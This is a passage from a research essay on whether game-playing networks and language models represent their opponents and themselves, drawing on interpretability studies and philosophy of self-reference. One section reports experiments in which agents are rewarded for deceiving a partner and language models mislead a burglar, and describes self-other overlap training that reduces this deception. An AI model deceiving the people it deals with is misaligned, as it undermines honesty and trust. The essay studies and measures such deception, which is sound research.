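The percentages count a draw as half a win. The drop after subtracting the vector is weaker evidence than the rise after adding it, because many kinds of damage could make a model play worse. Still, more than 98% of moves were legal in all conditions. The large improvement after random openings is harder to explain as an effect of damage. Karvonen suggests that the model treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak moves. The skill probe's results support this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

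The vector changed the strength of the model's own moves, so it seems to describe the player whose moves the model is predicting, not the opponent. A model that imitates players should choose a weak move if it infers that the player it is imitating is weak. But an agent that plays to win should keep its own moves strong when it infers that its opponent is weak, and perhaps set a trap.

The experiment also doesn't establish whose skill the model tracks. An early version of the probe predicted White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network. But chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so the probe might be detecting Black's rating or the general standard of the game. A researcher could test this on games between badly mismatched players, using one probe for the rating of the player about to move and another for the opponent's. If the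 model tracks the two ratings separately by role, the estimates should swap after every move.

Skill was easiest to read from the last layer, while piece positions were easiest to read somewhat earlier. Karvonen guesses that the model works out the board and some candidate moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then influences which move it picks. If so, probing only the middle layers, where board features are clearest, could miss opponent-specific encoding.

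### Can play reveal an individual?

A network can be trained to identify a player from its moves. Wang and colleagues created 500 poker policies and trained an encoder, separate from the players, to produce similar summaries of two records of the same policy playing different opponents. A linear classifier then used the summaries to pick the right policy out of 500. It succeeded 47.9% of the time in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, and 57.8% in the somewhat larger Leduc poker, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

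The result shows that play can contain enough information to identify an individual, but an opponent could probably learn less during a game than the encoder did. The encoder receives each player's own observations, which in poker include that player's private cards. The policies were also unusually easy to tell apart. They were networks with random weights, and the researchers changed the standard way of setting those weights because it produced players that behaved too much alike. Agents trained to play well might be more similar.

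A network trained to identify players is also different from one that learns to identify them because doing so helps it win. The same caution applies to Baldwin's Othello network, which learned to predict moves by players with a favourite corner. To find a representation of the opponent's identity in a game-playing agent, a researcher would have to probe the agent's activations, using only what the agent had seen. An encoder like this one could first be trained on the same limited view to check that the moves contain enough information to identify the opponent.

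### Engines that are told about the opponent

Some engines have an input for the opponent's relative strength, so they don't have to infer that an opponent is weaker. The Go program KataGo plays some of its training games with one side searching more than the other, and its network receives the difference, measured in doublings. If Black searches four times as many positions as White, the input is +2 when Black is to move and −2 when White is. Users can also set this number by hand. A positive value makes KataGo play more aggressively, as if it were stronger than its opponent, which is useful when it has given the opponent a head start.

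This breaks the symmetry of plain self-play. Both sides still use the same network, but the expected result of a position can now depend on who has more search, so this information can help the network predict the result. The number is in the input, so finding it in the activations would not be a discovery. Testing what it changes would be more interesting. KataGo's network predicts the opponent's next move, so a researcher could hold the position fixed, vary the number, and check whether the predicted replies become weaker as the opponent's share of the search falls. If only the player's own moves changed, the network might have learned a bolder style without learning anything more specific about how the opponent will play.

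The number is a difference, however, so it has the same limitation as the value in a zero-sum game. Its sign reverses when the turn passes, and +2 could mean that the player searches more than usual or that the opponent searches less. A network could respond correctly with a single mirrored variable. Separate inputs for each player's amount of search would allow a researcher to vary one player's strength at a time, as the two ratings in Maia-2 do.

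Leela's contempt setting works outside the network. The user specifies Leela's assumed advantage in strength over its opponent, and the program adjusts the network's probabilities of a win, draw and loss before the search uses them. This raises the evaluation of drawish positions for the stronger side, so Leela is more likely to keep the game complicated. The engine plays differently against an opponent it treats as weaker, but for any given position the network receives the same input and computes the same activations, so probing it would find no trace of the setting.

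Volunteers have also trained Leela networks to play games they start without a knight or a queen. The network gets this asymmetry from the board position. Whether it also learns to expect mistakes depends on its training opponents. If they are consistently weaker, it can store that expectation in its weights, as the agents with favourite landmarks stored their partners' habits, and it still won't need a variable for the individual opponent.

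A plain self-play engine assumes that its opponent will play as it would, and the defeats that Wang, Gleave and colleagues inflicted on KataGo show that this assumption can fail badly. But it can't fully explain those defeats, because to lose from a winning position, KataGo must also have misjudged some positions. If it evaluated every position correctly, its chosen move in a winning position would keep the win against any reply, including one that KataGo would never play itself. A mistaken view of the opponent could then make it miss chances to exploit errors, but could not make it lose the game.

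An engine that predicts its opponents will play as it does rarely visits the positions an unusual opponent would aim for, so it gets little practice at judging them in training and searches them little during a game. More varied training opponents could correct those judgements without giving the network any way to recognise which opponent it faces. If the engine stopped losing to unusual opponents, that would not show that it represents them.

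## Do agents use the same internal code for themselves and for others?

An agent that has learned to choose its own moves already has much of what it needs to predict a similar opponent. It could run the same computation from the opponent's perspective, which would be a mirrored encoding. Agents built to do this play well against opponents like themselves. The evidence that networks learn to do this through training alone is much weaker, because a neuron that responds to both players may only be detecting something they have in common.

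### Inferring a goal by trading places

Raileanu and colleagues' agents use a method called Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent interprets another player's moves by running its own network from that player's position. At the start of an episode, the agent treats every goal the other player might have as equally likely. After each of the other player's moves, it calculates −log p, where p is the probability its network gives to that move from the other player's position. It then adjusts its estimate of the goal to reduce this number, usually ten times per move, while keeping the network's weights fixed. When it chooses its own move, it assumes the other player has the goal that now seems most likely. After the episode, reinforcement learning updates the weights using the agent's own reward.

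The researchers tested the method in three games. In the coin game, each player has a secret colour out of three, and both players receive

(coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the two players collect four coins of each player's colour and none of the third, they earn 32. Collecting two coins of the third colour as well would reduce this to 28, so each player benefits from working out its partner's colour. Self Other-Modeling agents collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the third, while three kinds of baseline agent collected the two equally often. Two of the baselines had learned to predict the partner's moves with about 50% accuracy, but they didn't gain useful knowledge of the partner's goal from this.

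In the competitive recipe game, the players need overlapping ingredients, and there are only enough for one of them to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75% to 80% of games against the baselines, but lost by a large margin to an agent that was given its opponent's true goal. Across the three games, it correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

In the door game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. An agent can interpret a partner's walk to the switch only if it has learned to do that job itself. Self Other-Modeling still did best on average, but its lead was smaller and it took longer to infer the goal.

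The method's main weakness is its assumption that the other player is like the agent, which Raileanu and colleagues planned to relax in later work. Suppose the agent collects stars first 80% of the time when it is making recipe A, and 30% of the time when it is making recipe B. It faces a player with the opposite habits. Whenever that player goes for the stars, the agent treats this as evidence for A, by a ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, when it is evidence for B. Watching for longer would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. The recipe game didn't test the assumption severely, because all the agents had first practised the same easier version of the game, and pure self-play can't test it, because there the assumption is true.

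In this design, the agent uses one set of weights for both players but stores the other player's goal separately from its own. A probe could therefore find a separate variable for the opponent even in a network that reasons about the opponent exactly as it reasons about itself.

### Neurons that respond to both players' distress

Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it observes another performing it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for something similar in small networks trained on a game called Frog and Toad. The two characters hop across a scrolling landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A character that runs out of energy is stuck, a state Wyrick calls distress, until it catches a fly or the other character gives it energy. The landscape scrolls only if both characters keep moving, so one stuck character holds up both.

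The networks take in 100 numbers that describe the state of the game and predict the best of four actions for Frog. They learned from about six million states of random play, each of which a program labelled with approximately the best action. They never played the game or took Toad's role, so "own distress" means Frog's distress and "the other's distress" means Toad's.

Wyrick measured how much each neuron's average activation rises when only Frog is in distress and when only Toad is, compared with when neither is. A neuron's score is the smaller of the two rises, and the average score over all neurons is the network's index. The network Wyrick examined most closely has two hidden layers of 17 neurons and chose the right action in 92% of test states. Four neurons in its first layer responded to both characters' distress. The table shows two of these and two that responded mainly to Toad's.

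| Neuron | Neither in distress | Only Frog | Only Toad | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.036 |

Neuron 3, for example, has a score of 0.040 − 0.005 = 0.035. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat lower values for Frog's distress.)

The way the game encodes distress might explain the shared neurons simply. The input marks a hopping Frog with a 4, a hopping Toad with a 5, and either character in distress with a 9. Suppose a neuron adds up these codes and outputs whatever exceeds 9. It would output 0 when both characters are hopping, 5 when only Frog is in distress, 4 when only Toad is, and 9 when both are. This is close to the pattern of neuron 3, and the neuron can produce it without distinguishing Frog from Toad. It would also output 4 when Frog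 is helping and Toad is hopping, because the code for helping is 8. Wyrick reports that neuron 3 occasionally spikes when neither character is in distress, which might be due to codes like this.

A researcher could test this explanation by retraining the network with different codes for the two characters' distress, one high and one low. If shared neurons still appeared, the network would have learned for itself that the two conditions are alike.

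Wyrick proposes that sharing requires a network too small to memorise every situation, characters that depend on each other, and some uncertainty about which character is which. The evidence for these conditions is limited. The networks with the highest index had one or two hidden layers, and most of those with the lowest had three, but the low-index networks were also worse at the task. In one training run, the index peaked soon after the network became competent, then fell as the network kept improving. The characters depend on each other in every game, so testing that condition would require a version in which a stuck character doesn't hold up the other.

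Wyrick also traced the connections between layers and found that the four shared neurons feed a second-layer neuron that promotes leaping ahead, while neurons 9 and 11 feed one that promotes helping. A third second-layer neuron receives input from both groups and also promotes helping, which Wyrick interprets as a form of empathy. Switching off the shared neurons would show whether the network's helping depends on them.

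Wyrick acknowledges that the network has no agency or identity and does not know that it is an agent, but argues that it must still distinguish the two characters' states to predict the best action. That is reasonable, because Frog should respond differently to its own distress and to Toad's. But the network could distinguish two characters without representing either as itself. The study shows that a small network can reuse neurons for two similarly coded inputs, not that it treats Toad's distress as its own. Wyrick mentions finding similar patterns in transformers, but a larger network wouldn't remove the ambiguity if the input still used the same code for both characters.

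### Training a network to overlap

Some researchers train networks to use similar activations for self and other. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) uses a training objective that pulls together the representations of actions an agent observes and the matching actions it performs. As in Self Other-Modeling, the sharing is part of the design.

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of training to reduce deception. In one experiment, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and a red agent doesn't, so red follows blue. In one version of the game, blue earns a reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. The researchers ran blue's network on an observation with red out of view ("self") and on the same observation with red placed in view ("other"). They defined overlap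 as the negative mean squared difference between the two sets of activations.

Agents with no incentive to deceive had a higher average overlap. With at least 500 episodes, this average distinguished honest from deceptive agents every time. When the researchers trained a deceptive agent to increase its overlap, it behaved much more like an honest one.

However, this measure captures how much red's presence changes blue's activations. It doesn't compare a representation of blue with a representation of red, because both observations are from blue's position and the network is choosing blue's next move in both. An agent that ignored red completely would have the highest possible overlap. An honest agent can ignore red and head straight for the goal, whereas a deceptive one has to keep track of red, so the difference in overlap could come entirely from how closely each tracks red.

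The experiments on language models come closer to comparing self and other. The researchers paired prompts in which "you" want to steal something with prompts in which "Bob" does, and trained the models to produce more similar activations for the two at one attention layer. They then gave each model a scenario in which it and a burglar wanted the same valuable object, and asked which room it would point the burglar to. The three models misled the burglar in 74%, 100% and 100% of cases before training, and in 17%, 9% and 3% afterwards. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

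The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. In a separate test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Two models stayed at 100% accuracy and the third fell only to 95%. The training may therefore have changed what the models recommend in such scenarios more than how they represent people. To test whether the self matters, a researcher could train another copy of each model to represent "Bob" and "Alice" more similarly. If deception fell just as much, the effect would not depend on overlap with the self.

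### Beliefs and emotions that differ between people

Separate codes are easier to recognise when the two parties' states can differ. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a small language model short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether a statement about the milk is true and whether Noor believes it. The examples include all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

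Linear probes could read whether the statement was true from many heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads were at chance, but some in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor believes a true statement only if she sees the swap, and a false one only if she doesn't. As with the disc colours in Othello, a linear probe can't combine two facts in this way, so the network must have done much of the combining itself.

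Steering the model along a direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while random directions had no effect. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. So the model seems to use information about a character's belief that is separate from what it represents as true. Zhu and colleagues treat the truth in the story as the model's own belief, which stretches the meaning of "self", since the model isn't a character in the story and has nothing to decide.

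In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared roles with identities in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, varying the two speakers' emotions independently. For each of 171 emotions, they found four directions in the activations, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking.

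The direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two directions for the non-speaker's emotion were also similar to each other, but nearly perpendicular to the speaker directions. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore encodes emotions by role, much like "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. It uses separate directions for the current speaker and the other character, but has no special directions for the assistant's emotions.

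Researchers would have found a shared code if they had compared only the assistant's emotion on its own turn with the human's emotion on the human's turn, and separate codes if they had compared only the two speakers' emotions within a single turn. They need to examine both speakers' emotions on both speakers' turns to distinguish the effect of role (who is speaking) from the effect of identity (human or assistant).

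### Two explanations for shared activations

If a feature is active for both players, the agent could be modeling the other player as itself, by running its own decision-making from the other's position. The feature could also be a single detector that works for any piece or player. A chess feature for "this piece is under attack" might respond to both sides' pieces because attacks work the same way for both, just as an edge feature in an image network responds to the edges of any object.

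Similarity scores can't separate these explanations, since both predict that the activations will be alike. It helps to look for something that only the agent has. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example. Its system had to pick out a robot's own body when an identical robot stood beside it in a simulated scene. The system compared the robot's joint angles with each visible body at the same moment, and was right 99.5% of the time. The joint angles helped because they belonged to only one of the robots, whereas a detector for robot bodies would have responded equally to both.

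Researchers could create such a private property in a game-playing agent by fine-tuning its policy to prefer one of two equally good moves, such as developing a knight before a bishop. The training should not include any examples of the opponent's moves. They would then check whether the agent now predicts that the opponent will do the same. If the agent predicts the opponent by running its own decision-making, its predictions should shift toward the same preference. If the two players share only detectors for features of the board, its predictions should stay the same, because the new preference doesn't change what is on the board.

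Researchers could calibrate this test on the agents of Raileanu and colleagues. Self Other-Modeling uses the same weights to choose its own moves and to predict the other player's, so the habit would have to carry over to its predictions. The baseline predicts the other player with a separate network, so the habit should not carry over as long as fine-tuning doesn't change that network. KataGo would then be a natural subject, because its network already has one output for its own move and another for the opponent's reply. Fine-tuning could still change the second output by accident, so the researchers should also train in an unrelated habit and check that each habit changes only the matching predictions.

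## What would a positive or a negative result show about self-knowledge?

Even if a habit trained into an agent's own play carried over to its predictions of the opponent, this would not show that the agent represents the opponent as similar to itself, or that it represents itself at all. Philosophers have studied a similar case in people, who can know a lot about someone without realising that they themselves are that person.

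### Six claims about a self-play network

Suppose White is considering the rook check on a8 in the endgame of king and rook against king and pawn. The table lists six claims about the network, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what each would mean in this position.

| Claim | In the rook endgame |
|---|---|
| It marks which pieces belong to the side to move | The rook is "mine" and the pawn is "yours" |
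| It computes the opponent's options | After the check, Black's king can go to g7 or h7 |
| It represents the opponent as having a policy | Black will choose g7 80% of the time |
| That policy matches its own | With the black pieces, the network would also choose g7 80% of the time |
| It represents the match | Black chooses as I would |
| It represents itself as the trained system that is playing | I am the trained network that is choosing White's moves |

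The input to AlphaZero and Leela already separates "mine" from "yours", so evidence that a network can learn this distinction has to come from other networks, such as Othello-GPT. To show that a network represents the opponent's options, a researcher has to find information in it that the input doesn't give directly, then show that the network uses that information. Probes for mate threats found such information in AlphaZero, and in one position, editing a Leela feature for squares defended by an enemy rook showed that Leela used it.

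A policy gives each option a probability. A strong opponent's most likely reply is usually its best one, so a feature that seems to mean "Black will go to g7" might only mean "g7 is Black's best square". Testing the network against an opponent with a predictable weakness would distinguish the two. Suppose the best reply to a certain move leaves the player with a value of 0, a mistake leaves the player with +0.8, and this opponent makes the mistake 70% of the time and otherwise plays the best reply. The network should value the move at 0 if it calculates the value from the best reply, and at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if it uses the opponent's policy.

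Even then, the network might have learned the value of 0.56 directly from the results of games. If it instead calculates the value from a represented policy, reducing the represented probability of the mistake to 20% should lower the value to 0.16.

To test whether the represented policy matches the network's own, a researcher can have the network choose the opponent's move and compare its move probabilities with those in the represented policy. Any two strong players will agree on many moves, so the comparison needs a second network that is equally strong but trained separately. Suppose the two networks choose different replies in 1,000 positions. If the opponent policy represented in the first network favors that network's own choice in 900 of them, the network represents something close to its own policy and not just good play in general. The researcher would find this match by comparing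 the two policies, which the network itself might never do.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

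Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Then he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry therefore calls "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where or when.

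In a variant of the story, there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle. Perry sees his own reflection, takes it for the other shopper and says, correctly, "He is making a mess." His belief is about a particular person he can see, who is in fact himself, but it would make him speed up to catch the other shopper.

The best argument that self-play forces an agent to model itself is that the agent must anticipate its opponent's replies, which in self-play come from its own policy p. If the agent assigns each possible reply a probability q, and training penalises it by −log q for the reply the opponent makes, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal p, so learning to predict the opponent also means learning to model its own policy.

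The argument holds for what the agent models, but it doesn't follow that the agent represents the policy as its own. Similarly, Perry was following himself but did not think of the shopper he was following as himself. Two agents that make the same predictions receive the same penalty, even if only one represents the predicted policy as its own. The argument also assumes more than AlphaZero's training requires, because the network has no output for the opponent's reply and can absorb the effect of typical replies into its value estimate.

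Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it, and to explain their actions by the state. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which leads each to check their own cart, though each has a belief about a different person. This suggests looking for a state that changes a network's choices in a distinctive way, since activations can carry information about the network's policy without having that effect.

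### When would recognising a copy change a move?

Recognising himself changes what Perry should do. In chess, recognising a copy would make no difference to the best move, which is the move a with the highest

Σ q(r | a) · V(a, r)

where q(r | a) is the probability that the opponent replies with r, and V(a, r) is the value to the player after that reply. The formula includes the opponent's policy but not whose policy it is. A stranger with exactly the same policy would call for the same move, so chess gives a self-play agent no reason to represent the match.

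Recognising a copy of itself can matter to an agent in games where both players act at once. Suppose each player chooses left or right, and both earn 1 point if their choices differ and 0 if they match. An agent expects its opponent to choose left 60% of the time. If the opponent is a stranger who does this, the agent should always choose right, which earns 0.6 points on average. If the opponent is a copy that makes the same calculation, both will always choose right and earn nothing. Against a copy, it is better to randomise. If both choose left with probability p, each earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at 0.5 points when p = 0.5.

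If an agent randomises against copies of itself, that would not prove that it recognises them as copies. It could learn from its rewards to randomise against a certain type of player without representing that it belongs to that type.

An extension of the habit test could check this. Researchers would train an agent against copies of itself and other agents of equal strength, giving it enough of each opponent's past play to tell them apart. They would then train a new habit into the agent's own moves and compare its predictions on the same recorded games before and after that change.

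| How the agent predicts opponents | Predictions for copies | Predictions for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own decision-making for everyone | Change | Change |
| Stores a separate description of each type | No change | No change |
| Uses its own decision-making only for players it classes as copies | Change | No change |

If only the agent's predictions about copies of itself change, it is using its own policy to predict copies specifically. If it simply reused its own decision-making for every player, its predictions about other players would change too.

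We might accept this as a modest form of representing the match, and Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021) helps to explain why. Millikan agrees with Perry that people need a special way of thinking about themselves in order to act, but denies that it is indexical. A listener who hears "I" has to find out who is speaking, but a thinker never has to check whose head a thought is in. She compares a thinker's inner term for herself to a name that is "active", meaning connected to what the thinker knows how to do. If she had amnesia, for instance, she could also have an ordinary mental name for Ruth Millikan that lacked this connection.

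A network's code for "type 1 opponent" could accurately describe the network's own policy and still be just an ordinary name. If changing that policy also changed the network's predictions for type 1, the code would start to work like an active name.

### Knowing which player one is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* describes self-conscious subjects as aware of themselves as themselves. The last of the six claims in the table is a version of this that doesn't require consciousness. Lewis (1979) argues in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that even complete information about the world would not be enough for this kind of self-knowledge.

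One of his examples, taken from Perry, is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library without learning that he is the man in the biography or which aisle he is in. In a more extreme example, two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

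Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone, for example, ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. The two gods share all properties of this kind. Each lacks a belief such as "I live on the tallest mountain", which ascribes a property that only one of them has.

Two copies of a network could be in the gods' position if each received a full record of their game, including that copy A plays White on one machine and copy B plays Black on another. Neither copy could work out from the record which one it is. Lingens can work out who and where he is because he can combine what he has read with what he perceives of the library from where he stands. A network would similarly need an input tied to it alone.

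Nothing in the input to AlphaZero's network distinguishes a real decision from one of the opponent's simulated turns. In a match against Stockfish, a variable meaning "I am the side to move" would be wrong whenever the search simulated Stockfish's turn.

To support the strongest claim, researchers would need an agent with richer inputs, including some record of its own earlier computations. They could give it reports about several named systems, just as Lingens reads about several people. One report might state that System 4 misjudges rook endgames. If the agent is System 4 and can work this out from its own record, it should avoid rook endgames or evaluate them less confidently, but it should not do so if the report is about an equally strong System 5. The reports could also describe how each system was trained, to test whether the agent applies facts about training to itself.

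Another of Lewis's cases shows that activations alone can't reveal whether a belief about oneself is true. Heimson is a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. His head might match Hume's in every respect that matters to his beliefs, so both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume is right.

The second network in the thought experiment about saved games is in Heimson's position. If the first network somehow represented "I generated these games", the second would too, but the second's representation would be false. We could tell which network was correct only from their histories.

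### A viewpoint without a self

Lewis remarks that a portable map is no less accurate for lacking a dot that marks its own location. Schellenberg (2016), in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*, uses several maps to show what a dot can represent. One map has no dot, one has a dot labelled with a name such as "Sam", one has a dot labelled "here", and one has a dot labelled "me". Only the last represents the map's user as such.

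Each of these has a matching chess input. A diagram of white and black pieces has no dot. Adding "White to move" adds a named dot. Dividing the pieces into "own" and "opponent's" and turning the board around is closer to "here", because it shows the position from one side. To represent "me", the input would also need a marker for this particular system.

Schellenberg's maps are part of a discussion of Christopher Peacocke, who holds that some conscious creatures represent their surroundings without representing themselves. A review of his book *The Mirror of the World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his comparison with a mirror, which reflects what is around it but not itself, unless someone holds up a second mirror. Self-play resembles the two-mirror case because each player's model of the other is also a model of itself, though the player need not represent it as one.

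Peacocke thinks that a creature without any self-representation could do very little. He gives the example of a creature that absorbs food from the liquid around it and releases chemicals near dangerous objects. Schellenberg argues that a creature could do much more without self-representation, including acting intentionally with its body. To see a tilted coin as round, for instance, a perceiver has to allow for its viewing angle. It therefore has to represent the place from which it perceives and would act, and be able to allow for a change of place. This requires a "here" with directions such as up and left, but the perceiver doesn't have to represent itself as the one who is there.

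If Schellenberg is right, even sophisticated play from a point of view is poor evidence that a network represents itself. The division between "mine" and "yours" is also poor evidence, whether the designers built it into the input or the network learned it from the moves, as Othello-GPT did. A separate code for the opponent's policy would add information about the opponent, but it too could exist without a representation of the self. Reversing perspective to find the opponent's threats only requires the network to change which side it evaluates the board from, not to represent itself.

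### Can an agent act without "I"?

Some philosophers doubt that the first person is special. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever argue that the case of the two gods is just another instance of Frege's puzzle of how someone can believe something about the morning star but not about the evening star, although both are Venus. On this view, Perry's failure to recognise himself as the messy shopper is an ordinary failure to realise that two descriptions fit the same person. Morgan (2023) expects most people to reject this comparison.

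Cappelen and Dever also offer an account of action without "I", summarised in a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In their account, an agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. Its intentions can be entirely in the third person, and an intention produces behaviour when its content matches an item in the inventory. Someone using a fax machine, for example, needs to represent the buttons and their positions but not themselves. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) call such explanations impersonal.

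A chess engine fits this account well. Its inventory is the list of legal moves for the side to move. If White is to move and the search selects "rook to a8", the program plays it, and the instruction doesn't need to mention who is playing. Predicting that Black will reply "king to g7" doesn't make the program play that move, because it isn't on White's list.

The reviewer objects that people often deliberate between several actions in their inventory, and that the action they finally intend is their own. An engine also compares several moves it could make, but by counting how often its search visits each one. Either this isn't deliberation in the reviewer's sense, or deliberation doesn't require a first-person thought. Perry still maintains, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), that some indexicals are essential in the sense he originally intended.

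Researchers can choose an experiment largely without settling this dispute. The accounts of Perry, Millikan, and Cappelen and Dever all require something that connects information to action, whether a belief state, an active name or a match with an inventory. Lewis's theory also supports looking at action first. Holton (2005) notes that it puts the first-person element in the attitude rather than its content, so there may be no "I" in the content for a probe to find. Researchers should therefore test whether information about a system changes that system's own choices, as with the reports about System 4, before they search for a feature that means "me".

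### Reusing a computation without recognising anyone

A mirrored encoding can seem closer to self-recognition than a separate code for the opponent, because the network applies to the opponent what it uses for itself. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, gives a reason to expect such reuse. Simulation theory holds that people understand others partly by using their own minds as a model. Gordon asks why a system would need a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in with fewer resources.

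Using one code for both players also reduces the need to recognize that they are alike. Gordon proposes that the brain initially codes inputs in an "agent-neutral" way, shared between self and others, which reduces the need to attribute mental states explicitly. If a network's code for "this piece is under attack" is neutral in this sense, it represents neither player as the self, and the network can use it for both sides without judging them to be alike. The neurons that Wyrick found to respond to both characters' distress could be neutral in the same way.

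Philosophers disagree about how much self-knowledge it takes to simulate another mind. Alvin Goldman argues that a simulation theory needs introspection to explain our concepts of mental states. Michael's *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon's version, which does without introspection, against Goldman. Even if Goldman is right about people, a network can run a computation from the opponent's side and use the result without having any concept of a mental state, so a mirrored encoding alone can't show that it has one.

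An agent should also be able to withdraw recognition when the evidence counts against it. If Perry found the sack in his cart intact, he would stop thinking that he was the messy shopper. An agent that treats every opponent as a copy of itself, as AlphaZero's search does, therefore hasn't recognised any of them as a copy.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose researchers look for a variable that distinguishes copies from strangers and find nothing. How much this shows depends on how likely they were to find the variable if it existed. Say they initially give it a 30% chance of existing, and their method would detect it half the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After a null result, the probability is

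0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 18%

If their method would detect the variable 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 2%.

The method may fail because the probe is too simple, as linear probes for disc colour were in Othello-GPT, or because it is applied to the wrong layer.

Researchers could estimate the method's chance of detecting a variable by planting one. They would give several networks an input that marks copies, train them on a game where the marker helps, and check how often the method finds it in later layers. This rate is probably an upper limit, because a variable that the network had to infer might be harder to find.

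Too little variety in the training opponents can also produce a null result, as the argument from a constant opponent predicts. Similarly, Millikan points out that a honey bee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for either, so a bee can't change one part to show a direction relative to the moon. She suspects that people's intentions usually leave out the self for a similar reason, since an intention only ever guides the person who has it.

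AlphaZero's value output estimates the result of a game in which the network plays both sides. The network doesn't need an activation that represents itself to make this estimate, because its training never includes another player. A network's outputs can therefore depend on facts about the network even if it has no internal variable for itself. A null result would be evidence against such a variable, but the outputs could still depend on those facts. Researchers could measure this dependence by comparing the network's values with the results of games between other players.

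Finally, a probe of the network can miss a model split between the network and the search. In AlphaZero, the search follows a fixed rule when it uses the network's policy for both players, so neither part needs to represent the opponent as a copy of the engine. If an engine instead learned when to use its own policy for the opponent and when to use another, that choice could carry information about whether the opponent is a copy. Researchers would need to record which policy the search selects against each opponent, as well as the network's activations.
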